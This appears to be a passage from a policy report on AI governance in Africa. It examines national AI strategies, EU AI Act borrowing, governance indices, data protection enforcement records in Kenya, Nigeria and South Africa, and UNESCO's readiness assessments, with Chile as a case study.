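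A government AI office can survive without ever doing its job. Suppose that donors, ministers and foreign investors judge a new office by whether it has a law, an organisation chart and an action plan. These are easy to see from outside, but finding out whether the office resolves complaints takes time and local knowledge. An official who pursues a powerful lender risks a lawsuit and a call from a minister, and gains little if the office's funding depends on its documents. This can happen even when officials act sensibly and honestly.

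The three scholars also warn against giving an office too many tasks before it can handle them. When this happens, the office fails, its staff learn to work around the rules, and the next reform adds another law. They recommend starting with a problem that people in the country want solved, trying a modest solution, checking the result soon afterwards and adjusting. For AI, this might mean asking a data protection office to resolve complaints about loan apps before Parliament makes it responsible for every AI system in the country.

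Some features of the African plans fit the theory. Kenya's indicators count documents. Ghana and Rwanda both had help from the German aid agency GIZ, and both planned a Responsible AI Office, which suggests a shared template. Ghana's office had still not been set up in 2026.

The theory is easy to overuse. Every institution starts as a document, so a real regulator and an imitation look alike in their first year. Kenya's data protection law took effect in November 2019, but the country had no commissioner until November 2020. It would have been wrong to call the law mimicry in the summer of 2020. Rwanda's new agency also deserves time before it is judged. The diagnosis is sound only when an office has had time and money and still does not do its task, which nobody can establish by reading a strategy.

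### Should African states copy the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses only if the provider meets a set of duties. Most other systems face light rules or none. Scoring a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so in a country that copied the Act faithfully, the firm behind Achieng's loan app would have to assess the system's risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight before putting the app on the market. The regulator would need people who could read that documentation and tell whether it was true.

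The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills both take this approach. Technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue against it in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). They agree that Africa needs AI legislation and don't think the European approach is bad in itself. Their first objection is that African states have not enforced the technology laws they already have. Many countries passed data protection laws but either set up no oversight body or didn't give it enough money. Under the same conditions, a new AI law would probably go unenforced too.

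The two scholars also object that European law assumes mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights, and that its rules do not carry over cleanly where these are missing. They want legislators to begin by finding out how companies and governments use AI in their own country, who controls the data and who bears the harm. One of their examples is automated content moderation, which performs poorly in African languages, a problem that a law copied from the EU could easily miss.

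The case for borrowing is mostly practical. Drafting an AI law from scratch takes specialists whom most ministries lack, while a borrowed text comes with definitions, guidance and eventually court rulings. Borrowing may also help trade. The EU's rules apply to foreign firms that sell into its market, which is part of what scholars call the "Brussels effect". *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, traces this effect among other external influences. An African developer that exports to Europe already has to follow the Act, and similar rules at home would spare it from meeting two standards. The AU suggests the Act as a practice for member states to consider.

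Kenya's record offers little support for the view that borrowing a foreign law speeds up legislation. Its bill used the European model and has still stalled, because copying a text does not settle the political argument about what it will cost local firms.

The trade argument for copying the EU AI Act is good for exporters but weak for everyone else. A report summarised by iAfrica puts the Act's compliance costs at up to €400,000 for providers of high-risk systems. A Kenyan lender with no European customers does not pay this now, but might face similar costs if Kenya copied the Act in full. Even an exporter would save little unless European authorities accepted assessments made in Nairobi, which would require an agreement with the EU as well as a matching law.

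The strongest evidence for borrowing foreign law comes from data protection. Kenya's data protection Act includes a right against decisions made by software alone that closely follows European law, and the country's commissioner has enforced the Act in hundreds of cases. Borrowed law can therefore work in a country with modest resources, and the objection that European rules don't fit such countries seems too broad.

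Whether a government should borrow a rule probably depends mainly on how much administrative capacity the rule needs. A right to a human decision needs one office that can receive a complaint and question the lender. Checking high-risk systems before they reach the market needs technical standards, qualified assessors and a regulator that knows which products are on sale. A government could reasonably adopt the right first and add the market checks when it has the staff. This would meet most of Yilma and Mutung'u's concern about enforcement, although a legislator who followed their advice would still have to study local harms before choosing which rights to copy.

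Kenya has a Senate bill on European lines and a roadmap with Chinese elements. The roadmap recommends "Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", which is nearly the title of rules that China issued in 2023, and proposes cooperation on education along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. If both the bill and the roadmap went ahead, firms could face two sets of concepts, and the regulators, which the roadmap already describes as fragmented, would have to reconcile them.

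### How the indices work

The Global Index on Responsible AI is one of two indices that shape much of the discussion of which countries are doing well. It measures how far governments and others protect people's rights as AI spreads. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, released the second edition on 8 July 2026, covering 135 countries, according to Financial Nigeria. The first edition, from 2024, covered 138 countries and 19 topics. For each topic in each country, it looked at government frameworks, government actions and the work of organisations outside government.

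Researchers collect the evidence country by country. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes an open competition to recruit them, and more than 150 gathered and validated over 100,000 data points for the index's second edition. Researchers who know a country's language and politics can find documents that an analyst abroad would miss. Validation matters because they can also differ in how generously they read an ambiguous text.

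The index separates binding frameworks from non-binding ones, so it is more useful than a list of strategies for judging regulatory capacity. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the average country in the Global South had a framework for 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, while the average in the Global North rose from 8.2 to 11.1. The South's average grew faster in percentage terms (88 per cent against 35), but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Most of the South's growth was in soft law, and 78 per cent of its frameworks are non-binding, against 42 per cent in the North.

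In Africa, 79.5 per cent of the governance indicators have no legal framework behind them and only 4.68 per cent are covered by fully binding law, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), a Moroccan news report on the index. The remaining 16 per cent or so have something weaker, so roughly 77 per cent of the existing frameworks fall short of fully binding law. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with the Center's figures for the Global South.

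The 79.5 per cent figure is best read as a measure of how little AI-specific rule-making African governments have done. Its unit is one topic in one country, so a small island state counts as much as Nigeria, and the figure does not show what share of Africans lack protection. It also does not show what share of AI uses are outside the law, because general laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act cover many of them. Africa's average score, 21.79 out of 100 against 35 worldwide, is also best read this way.

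The Center both scores governments and advises them on AI policy, and it led UNESCO's readiness assessments in nine African countries, according to its Global Center on AI Governance profile. Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO fund the index, and both supported Kenya's strategy. This does not show that the scores are biased, but the same small group of funders pays for some of the plans and for one of the main measures of them. A government might reasonably infer from this what kind of document its donors like to see.

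The other index, the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, estimates how well placed a government is to use AI in public services rather than to control it. The 2024 edition ranked 188 countries on 40 indicators under three headings: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition uses six headings: policy capacity, AI infrastructure, governance, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

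Under the 2024 method, the government heading made up a third of the total score and had four equal parts. One of them, "vision", depended on whether the country had an AI strategy, so publishing a first strategy added about eight points out of 100 by itself. Governments notice such scores. Kenya's strategy includes a table of its results on this index, and the later roadmap reproduces the 2024 ranking, although it wrongly credits the index to Stanford University.

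Some African researchers doubt that such global measures suit the continent. *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the existing assessments and concluded that they do not fully capture African states' progress. Existing laws and habits of consultation can help govern AI even where no document mentions it, but a search for AI policies will tend to miss them.

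### What a score cannot show about enforcement

Nigeria came first in Africa and 38th in the world in the 2026 responsible AI index. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) attributes this to its initiatives on AI literacy and on protecting children's rights online. Those initiatives have value, but Nigeria still had no AI law a month after the index came out, and its rank doesn't show what would happen if a Nigerian complained about an AI system.

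A map of national AI strategies can also fail to reflect regulatory capacity that a country already has. South Africa is missing from the World Bank's map because the government withdrew its draft in April, as Whitehead reported in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026). Its courts and regulators were no weaker in May than in March, but the map put it in the same category as states that have never had a working regulator of any kind.

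Scores also change slowly, even when enforcement changes quickly. Kenya's data protection law would earn the same credit whether the commissioner investigated every complaint that year or ran out of money, because the statute would be the same. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know how many complaints arrived, how long each took, whether firms paid their fines and how many decisions courts upheld. Few governments publish all of this, so it is reasonable for an index covering 135 countries to rely on documents. According to Financial Nigeria, the index's own main finding is that enforcement capacity and oversight have not kept pace with strategies and laws.

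The indices are an even weaker guide to which governments could carry out a risk agreement. According to Le360, five African countries (Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria) have recently adopted measures on AI safety, which will count in their favour in the indices. But such a measure could be a guideline on testing chatbots or a rule on cybersecurity, neither of which would give a government a list of the AI chips on its territory. Kenya, for example, could climb the rankings by adopting safety guidelines even if no official knew what customers were training in the new data centre at Baringo.

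## What data protection authorities have done

A record of complaints, rulings, fines and appeals, unlike an index score, can build up only if a regulator is doing its job. Case records are therefore the closest thing to direct evidence of what would happen to a complaint like Achieng's, although regulators usually count their own cases.

### Laws on paper and regulators at work

Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, counted 38 data protection laws among the AU's 55 member states at the end of March 2024. The consultancy Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) puts the total at about 45 after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law in January 2026. The payments company Yellow Card also counts 45, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down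 Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). The rise is plausible, since Raji and colleagues found four more countries with bills waiting to become law.

Yellow Card's other figure, 39 fully operational authorities, is harder to accept and is probably an upper limit. In about 2024 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted only 33, even though it included every authority that a government had set up or designated, even those not handling cases.

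Raji and colleagues also compared the enforcement rules in the 20 laws they could read in English. All 20 provide for a regulator and for criminal penalties. Seventeen let the regulator impose sanctions itself, 13 let victims sue for compensation, and 11 cover foreign firms that handle residents' data. Only ten clearly provide for compliance audits. Coding the laws required judgment. Agreement among the three researchers who did it was initially 0.35 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and reached 0.77 only after they discussed their differences and coded the laws again.

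By this coding, Lesotho's 2011 law looks stronger than Rwanda's. It provides for compliance audits and reaches foreign firms, while the researchers found no audits in Rwanda's law and could not determine whether it applies abroad. But *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), from the South African research organisation Cenfri, reports that Lesotho has never appointed the commission its law requires, so for more than a decade nobody has been responsible for those audits. Lesotho therefore falls short even of isomorphic mimicry, in which a government at least creates the office. Rwanda avoided having to build a new body by giving the work to its existing cybersecurity authority. Eswatini, Malawi and Zimbabwe did the same with their communications regulators.

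### Kenya's caseload

Kenya's record is unusually detailed. Its Office of the Data Protection Commissioner opened in November 2020 and by 31 May 2025 had received 7,611 complaints and resolved 7,497, according to its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025). It had also issued 247 determinations, 112 enforcement notices and 19 penalty notices, so about 3 per cent of complaints led to a formal ruling and about one in 400 to a fine. Most of the others presumably ended in rejection or a settlement. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) gives an example in which the office formally admitted 555 of more than 1,000 complaints, and 54 per cent of those admitted were about digital lenders.

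The most recent full-year figures are in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), which includes the regulator's own annual report. In the year to June 2025, the regulator received 2,071 complaints and issued 101 determinations. The auditor approved the accounts but gave no opinion on the performance figures, which contradict each other. The regulator reports 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in one place, and 16 and 20 in another. Seven penalties is more believable, because 20 is roughly the total for all years since 2020.

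By January 2026 the office had issued 110 more determinations than at the end of May 2025, but only one more penalty notice. It had also made 184 compensation orders in all, allAfrica reported, so it orders compensation far more often than it fines firms. Compensation helps someone in Achieng's position, who would get nothing from a fine, but it does less to deter a lender that mistreats thousands of borrowers, because the lender pays only the few who complain.

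The office had collected few of its fines. In the year to June 2025 it took in 754,454 shillings, about a quarter of the penalty against Mulla Pride alone. Fines came to less than 0.1 per cent of its budget, so the accounts do not support Juma and Faturoti's description of them as an important source of money for the regulator. Registration fees brought in 57.2 million shillings. The office has little to gain financially from punishing firms, which probably helps it to be fair. It has more to gain from registering them, but it registered only 6,965 firms and public bodies that year against a target of 10,000.

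### What the Kenyan office costs

The office's first budget was 11 million shillings, according to The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. Its budget for the year to June 2025 was 860.3 million shillings, or roughly $6.7 million, but its total revenue that year was about 5 per cent lower than the year before. The auditor noted that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the workforce, which implies a staff of around 100, including accountants and the people who run seven regional offices. The office hired twelve people during the year and named staff retention as a risk, because private firms want the same specialists.

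The 2025 to 2029 plan of Kenya's data protection office would cost 12.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 2.5 billion a year, of which the current budget would cover about a third. This is only a rough measure of the shortfall, since such plans include what an office would like to do as well as what the law requires. The office took its public awareness programme to 22 of Kenya's 47 counties and blamed its budget for missing the rest. It later warned Parliament that a shortfall of 24 million shillings, under 3 per cent of a year's budget, could delay six regional offices, according to Radio Generation's *Parliament told Sh9.3 billion gap could stall digital superhighway projects*.

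Kenya is negotiating an adequacy arrangement with the European Union, which may provide an outside test of its data protection. Under the arrangement, the EU would accept that Kenya protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Kenya would be the first African country with a mutual arrangement of this kind, according to Msafiri in *Kassait wins global privacy award*. A favourable decision would carry more weight than the office's own totals, though the EU also has trade reasons to reach one.

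### Nigeria's higher fines and thinner record

Nigeria started later. Until 2023 its main data protection rules were a regulation that the government's technology agency had issued without an act of parliament, and powerful firms disputed that it bound them. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 replaced it and created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. Juma and Faturoti's comparison shows how differently the two countries designed their regulators:

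| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a large firm | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 10 million naira or 2% of gross revenue, whichever is higher |
| Time limit on a complaint | 90 days | 45 days after a "pre-action conference", with no limit on the time before it |
| Who directs the regulator | A single commissioner | A commissioner who answers to a council |
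| Where the money comes from | National Assembly and registration fees | Largely from other regulators |
| Total fines in 2023 | About $124,700 | More than 350 million naira |

Nigeria's law threatens big companies much more than Kenya's because it sets the maximum fine at the higher of two amounts. A firm with a turnover equivalent to ten billion shillings could be fined 200 million shillings under the Nigerian formula, 40 times Kenya's maximum. Juma and Faturoti suggest that Kenya's drafters may have wanted to spare small businesses, but point out that the country's rule mainly protects large ones.

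Kenya's procedure is better than Nigeria's because complainants know when the office has to decide. A Nigerian complainant may wait indefinitely for the pre-action conference, where the commission hears from the accused firm. In one Nigerian case, a lender threatened to publicly shame a borrower who had defaulted, then got into his phone and sent out confidential information. At the conference, the company denied that it was a lender and said the phone numbers were not its own. Before it could consider the law, the commission had to prove who had made the calls, which requires telephone records and an investigator who can use them.

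The commission had published little about individual cases, so Juma and Faturoti had to reconstruct that case from a brief account in its 2023 annual report. They conclude that Kenya has made measurable progress while Nigeria is still dealing with basic problems. Nigeria has since become more active. WeeTracker reports a $500,000 fine on the pay-television company MultiChoice, four times the value of all Kenya's fines in 2023. According to Tech Hive Advisory, the commission gave universities and colleges 21 days in early 2026 to prove that they complied with the law.

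Nigerians can also sue without going through the commission. Tech Hive Advisory describes a High Court case in which a bank had to pay 2.3 million naira for running an automated loan-recovery process on a customer's data without adequate checks. The customer, whose problem was close to Achieng's, did not need a specialist regulator but had to be able to afford to sue.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin is a foreign project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity. Kenya's regulator suspended its operations in 2023 over data protection concerns. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on constitutional rights, took the matter to the High Court. In May 2025 the court found that Worldcoin's collection of biometric data was unconstitutional and broke the Data Protection Act. In early 2026 the regulator confirmed that the company had deleted the data, according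 to Tech Hive Advisory.

On paper, the order was carried out about two and a half years after the suspension. The evidence for the first part of the case was accessible because Worldcoin scanned people in person in Kenya. A regulator could establish what the company had told and offered them without examining its software. Checking a deletion is much harder. Copies of the data may exist in backups, on servers in several countries or inside a model the company has already trained on the scans, and a Kenyan officer has no power to search for copies abroad.

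Immaculate Kassait, whose term as commissioner ended in November 2026, named this weakness as she left. allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that her list of unfinished business includes legal reforms to let the office pursue cross-border cases through mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state obtains evidence for another. Her list also includes Kenya's ratification of the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The confirmation that Worldcoin deleted its scans therefore probably depended a good deal on the company's cooperation.

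Kenya's data protection commissioner could stop Worldcoin, but only a judge could declare that it had violated Kenyans' constitutional rights, and only if someone brought a case. In a separate case, a Kenyan court ruled that the commissioner can decide complaints and impose fines but has no jurisdiction over breaches of the constitution.

### Nigeria and Meta

In 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million after an investigation in which the data protection authority took part. Other African data protection fines average less than $1 million, according to Raji and colleagues. The case depended on the terms that WhatsApp set for its Nigerian users, which officials could read without access to Meta's servers. Meta appealed, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

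The data protection commission also brought a smaller case against Meta, which ended in a settlement. WeeTracker reports that details of the agreement have since caused some dissatisfaction. A settlement spares a regulator years of appeals and the risk of losing, but it usually means giving up part of the original order, and it produces no ruling that the commission could use against the next company. The two cases are good evidence that Nigeria can make a very large firm negotiate or defend itself, but weaker evidence that Meta now handles Nigerians' data differently. Someone would have to keep checking that after the payment.

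Nigeria's size also helped, because Meta has a strong reason to stay in Africa's most populous country and argue its case. Kassait described Kenya's talks with multinational technology companies as "always lopsided", because the country depends on other countries' cloud services and infrastructure. Lesotho would have less bargaining power than Kenya, even with a commission.

### South Africa's capacity complaints

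The South African Information Regulator is one of the best resourced in Africa, according to Cenfri, but it still reports severe capacity constraints, funding shortfalls and trouble keeping skilled staff. These problems delay enforcement. After the credit bureau TransUnion suffered a security breach in March 2022, the regulator took about two years to finish its investigation and issue an enforcement notice. Raji and colleagues warn that a firm can keep profiting from a breach during such a delay.

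In 2023 the regulator issued a single fine, of about $279,000, against the Department of Justice, whose minister is also responsible for the data protection law. The regulator was short of staff but still willing to punish the part of government closest to it, which suggests that a regulator can be independent without having much capacity.

The regulator has since found a way to check more organisations with less work, by having them do most of it. In early 2026 it sent selected organisations formal notices that gave them 14 days to submit a detailed compliance report and warned that inspections might follow. A dishonest firm can still submit a report that looks compliant, so the regulator needs staff who can tell which reports warrant an inspection.

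### Who appoints and who pays

A minister can weaken a regulator by appointing a loyal head, giving it instructions or paying it late. *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, by Abdulrauf, compares African laws with international standards and finds that they differ widely in how far they prevent this. South Africa's law protects its regulator best. The National Assembly recommends the members, and the president can remove one only after a committee of the Assembly has found misconduct, incapacity or incompetence. The regulator must still consult the finance minister about appointing staff.

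Ghana's data protection commission has little legal independence. The president appoints its board and executive director without having to consult anyone, the minister may give the board policy directives, and the finance minister approves part of its funding. Uganda's law does not guarantee its authority's independence and leaves the director's terms to the letter of appointment.

Kenya's process is more open. The Public Service Commission shortlisted 13 of the 152 applicants for Kassait's post, according to allAfrica. Parliament had approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as her successor by 2 December, about two weeks after Kassait's six-year term ended.

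Funding is the weaker point. Juma and Faturoti contrast Nigeria's commission, which depends on other regulators for funds and so risks being influenced by them, with Kenya's, which gets its money directly from the National Assembly. In practice, the Kenyan Treasury sends the money through the ministry's department for ICT and the digital economy, and the office reports that late payments disrupted its work. The same ministry promotes digital services and AI across government, so it handles the funding of the office that inspects these systems. There is no evidence that it has deliberately withheld money. Disputes elsewhere have been more open. In Mauritius the regulator complained that a funding cut had undermined its work, and in Nigeria someone sued the government for failing to fund the commission, as IAPP reports.

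Legal independence does not predict enforcement well. Uganda, with its bare statute, won its first criminal conviction under the data law in July 2025, and a director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent. But a government has little reason to protect a small lender. Independence matters most when the state breaks the rules, and there is little record of enforcement in such cases. Of the 46 audits Kenya's office did in the year to June 2025, 31 were of public bodies, but Kassait described the results of such scrutiny as recommendations. Both the Kenyan and the Nigerian laws also exempt much processing for national security.

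### Leaving the work to sector regulators

Cenfri proposes that overstretched data protection authorities share work with the regulators of banks, telecoms companies and other industries. Many of these regulators supervised how firms handled customers' data long before the new data protection laws. They could write and enforce detailed rules for their own industries under the data protection authority's oversight, or draft guidance jointly with it. Industry regulators could not replace the authority entirely, because the digital trade protocol of Africa's free trade area requires states to have a general data protection law.

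The strongest argument for relying on regulators other than data protection authorities is that some can revoke a lender's licence. A firm can treat a five-million-shilling fine as a business cost, but a lender that loses its licence has to stop lending. Nigeria had approved about 203 lending platforms by the end of 2023 and struck another 47 off its list. The fine on Meta also came from a regulator outside data protection. The argument is even stronger for Lesotho, which has a central bank that could protect borrowers but no functioning data protection commission.

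Cenfri's examples are less convincing. The South African codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus came from industry associations, and the overstretched Information Regulator still had to approve them. Britain's financial and data regulators cooperate closely, but both have far more staff than most African regulators. Cenfri also gives no figures on how many staff at African sector regulators could examine a scoring model, and these regulators may be looking for the same few specialists as everyone else.

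Sector regulators also cannot cover every case. A bank regulator can deal with Achieng's lender if the lender has a licence. Worldcoin fitted no existing industry, so no sector regulator would have been obliged to act. Government departments have no licence that a regulator could withdraw. A sensible division would give routine supervision of licensed firms to the regulators that already inspect them, and leave unlicensed firms, new products and the state to the data protection authority. Nigeria's data and telecoms regulators began something like this with an agreement in February 2026. It will work only if the two decide in advance who handles a complaint, because otherwise each may leave it to the other.

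### From personal data to AI

Data protection law already covers a good deal of everyday AI. Of the 39 African laws that IAPP examined, 35 recognise a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone. Regulators have also used their ordinary powers against AI products. In 2019, Morocco's regulator suspended the use of facial recognition for seven months, then extended the ban to the end of 2020. In 2023, Senegal's regulator refused a company's request to monitor its employees with facial recognition.

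In these cases the regulators asked what data a system would collect, for what purpose, and whether the risk to people's privacy was justified. A lawyer can answer such questions from documents, but following data into a model is harder. Kassait described organisations that collect personal information for one purpose and then feed it into AI tools to develop products, with the data passing between several firms on the way. Her office has issued guidance on this, but to enforce it an investigator would need access to training records, and often to a company abroad. Testing whether a lender's model treats two similar borrowers differently also takes statistical skill, which an office does not need in order to rule on abusive text messages.

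Inspecting a large computing site would require different skills. An inspector would have to count chips, read electricity and network records, and judge whether the machines were doing the work the operator had declared. Engineers who can do this are even scarcer than privacy lawyers. There would also be no complainant. Kenya's office completed 13 investigations on its own initiative in the year to June 2025, against more than 2,000 complaints from the public. It missed its target of 50 audits because some private firms could not afford accredited auditors. And if thousands fewer organisations than expected sign up to a mandatory register, an operator with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

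The legal skills carry over much better. Kenya's office knows how to keep a register, demand records, apply for a warrant, write an order and defend it before a judge, and it could teach all of this to the officials of a new technical unit. Giving the new task to the office would be riskier, because its staff of about 100 already have 2,000 complaints a year to resolve, each within 90 days. When the office was new, Kassait recalled, institutions that received its letters would ask, "Who are you?" The office took about five years to reach 100 determinations a year. A unit for computing sites would also start out unknown, and it would have fewer qualified people to hire.

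## How support is given and what evaluations and trials show

Donors hope to help new regulators get to work faster than Kenya's data protection office did. Most of their money for AI governance seems to go to assessments, advice, workshops and training, and little of it to wages for staff to handle complaints. There is very little direct evidence on whether such help produces functioning regulators, so much of the answer has to come from older reforms in other parts of government.

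### UNESCO's readiness assessment

The most widespread form of support is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It binds nobody, but it told UNESCO to develop a way for countries to find out how prepared they were to carry it out. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the steps:

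1. A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO picks the country after talking to its field offices. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, so that ministries will hand over information.
2. UNESCO helps to form a national team of officials from several ministries, academics, companies, civil society groups and its own staff.
3. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and puts its findings together.
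4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan of work with it.
5. The team fills in a long questionnaire on law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure.
6. A workshop halfway through deals with missing data. A later one presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, which recommends institutions to create or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later.

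Field offices can adapt these steps to the country and the budget. According to UNESCO (2025), more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment by late 2025. Three funders account for most of them. Japan has paid for 24 countries, the European Commission is supporting 18, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has taken on 15.

The questions about national strategies are good because the team has to say whether one body leads the work, whether the strategy has a budget, and whether anyone has assessed its results. An honest answer for Kenya would show that its strategy has no budget line, which an index that gives credit for publishing a strategy would not capture.

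The questions about computing are much less detailed. They cover the number of data centres, the distance to the nearest one and any policy on cloud computing, but not the number of AI chips or what customers use them for. Kenya's assessment found nine data centres, most of them in Nairobi. An official preparing for a risk agreement would learn where to start looking, but not whether any of the nine could host a large training run.

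The answers also come largely from the ministries being assessed. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that ran Chile's assessment, found that governments may resist if they expect to do badly. Busy officials told the consultants little when approached one by one, but they were keen to describe their AI work in a group when nobody mentioned evaluation. The firm joked that some did so even when they had no such work. Playing down the evaluation is a reasonable way to get cooperation in a planning exercise, but it would seriously weaken a report that rival governments had to trust.

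### What became of Chile's recommendations

Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's readiness assessment, in 2023, so its government has had the longest time to act. The assessment took less than a year and involved more than 300 people. The *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) makes twenty recommendations, ten of them priorities. Each recommendation on regulation lists the institutions responsible and a deadline, usually 2024, but no cost.

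| Recommendation | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass the data protection bill, which creates an agency | Law passed in 2024; agency not yet at work; start of the law delayed to October 2027 |
| Pass the cybersecurity bill, which creates an agency | Law passed in 2024; agency at work since 2025 |
| Create a specialised body to monitor AI | Part of an AI bill still before the Senate |
| Update the national AI policy | Done in May 2024; not binding |

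The recommendation for a data protection law succeeded in parliament but then stalled. The law required the new agency to be running by 1 June 2026, six months before companies had to comply. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported that in August the agency still did not exist, and that associations of large companies were asking to postpone the law because nobody could tell them how the agency would apply the rules.

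The government agreed, officially because companies and public bodies needed time to adapt and the agency needed time to write its rules, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). Senators voted 33 to 6 for a new date of 15 October 2027 and enlarged the agency's council from three members to five, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The lower house gave its approval on 19 November. The amended law also lets the president name the council early so that the agency can publish its criteria before the law takes effect, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). This is a sensible repair that leaves the substance of the law unchanged. But a Chilean in Achieng's position will have waited about four years from UNESCO's recommendation for an office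 that can take her complaint under the new law.

The proposed AI body has faced more difficulty. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024, together with the updated national policy, and UNESCO (2024) announced both as the result of its recommendations. The lower house passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. After the government changed, President José Antonio Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was by August 2026 calling the bill incongruous and planning to replace the whole text with one closer to the approach of the United States or Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026).

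Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that her draft met technical, legal and budget objections from other parts of the government, including the finance ministry, which disliked a generous tax allowance for technology firms. A Senate committee waited for the new text, did not get it, and unanimously approved the old bill in principle. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) gives 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments. The bill would create an institution to supervise compliance, fine firms and audit high-risk systems, but after three years Chile still has no such institution.

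It is hard to say how much of this UNESCO caused. The data protection and cybersecurity bills were already well advanced in Congress when UNESCO urged their passage. The science ministry had wanted to update the AI policy anyway, and Foresight describes the assessment as complementary to that work. Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology* reports that the updated policy incorporated all the recommendations and that the then minister, Aisén Etcheverry, found them invaluable for focusing the update. The assessment therefore probably shaped a non-binding document and may have helped to get an AI body included in a bill, but there is no visible budget line that resulted from it.

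Chile is also a favourable case. It is a high-income member of the OECD, it had an AI policy before the consultants arrived, and one ministry badly wanted the result. Foresight argued in 2024 that Chile's policy had survived a change of government because so many people had helped to write it. The AI bill has fared less well under the next government. Wide consultation may protect a policy that places no burden on anyone, but it gives much less protection to a regulator that would impose duties on firms.

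Other countries have had less time to act on their assessments. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, too recently to judge what laws or offices have followed. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) describes fragmented institutions and no final AI strategy, and will be most useful as a baseline. In El Salvador, the national AI agency cooperated in the assessment, and the authorities presented the findings together with a new national strategy. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that, according to the assessment, the country's legal and institutional framework has strengthened its position in regional readiness indicators. An assessment that helps launch a government's own strategy is unlikely to focus on the limits of its regulators.

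The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a parallel series of assessments with a different emphasis. It argues that AI often reaches a government through procurement, suppliers' platforms and sector programmes, so assessing "readiness" should mean finding out which conditions already hold a country back. This seems right for most ministries. Officials can also use a contract with a software supplier to demand access to records, without needing a new law.

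### The OECD toolkit and help from single governments

The OECD is instead preparing general guidance that any government could use. Its AI Policy Toolkit, which is still in development, is meant to give practical advice on designing and carrying out policies in line with the OECD's AI principles. The OECD held its two-day Nairobi workshop in March 2026 to learn what officials from 12 African countries needed. The French development agency (AFD) and Britain's FCDO supplied money and technical help, and Kenya's digital ministry co-hosted.

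Participants discussed shared problems in a roundtable, followed by panels on farming, African language models and regulation. Drawing on the discussion of regulation, the OECD wants governments to list the AI skills that regulators and policy-makers in priority sectors need, include AI in ordinary civil service training, and hold regular exchanges between officials at similar stages. It sees few ways for governments to influence AI systems developed and run abroad, beyond taxing the revenue that foreign firms earn locally and attaching conditions to market access.

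Regular exchange may be the most useful of these. A Kenyan investigator who has written a hundred rulings can probably teach a colleague from Malawi more about loan apps than a consultant can. But a two-day meeting can only start such an exchange. The published account of the workshop comes from the OECD, which organised it. The obvious measure of success would be whether any of the 12 governments enforces an existing law differently a year later.

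Bilateral donors have mainly supported the early stages of rule-making, for example by helping Kenya write its AI strategy. Foreign specialists add most at this stage, because a small ministry may write one AI strategy in a decade and has no reason to employ full-time strategy writers. This stage is also the cheapest and the easiest to finish.

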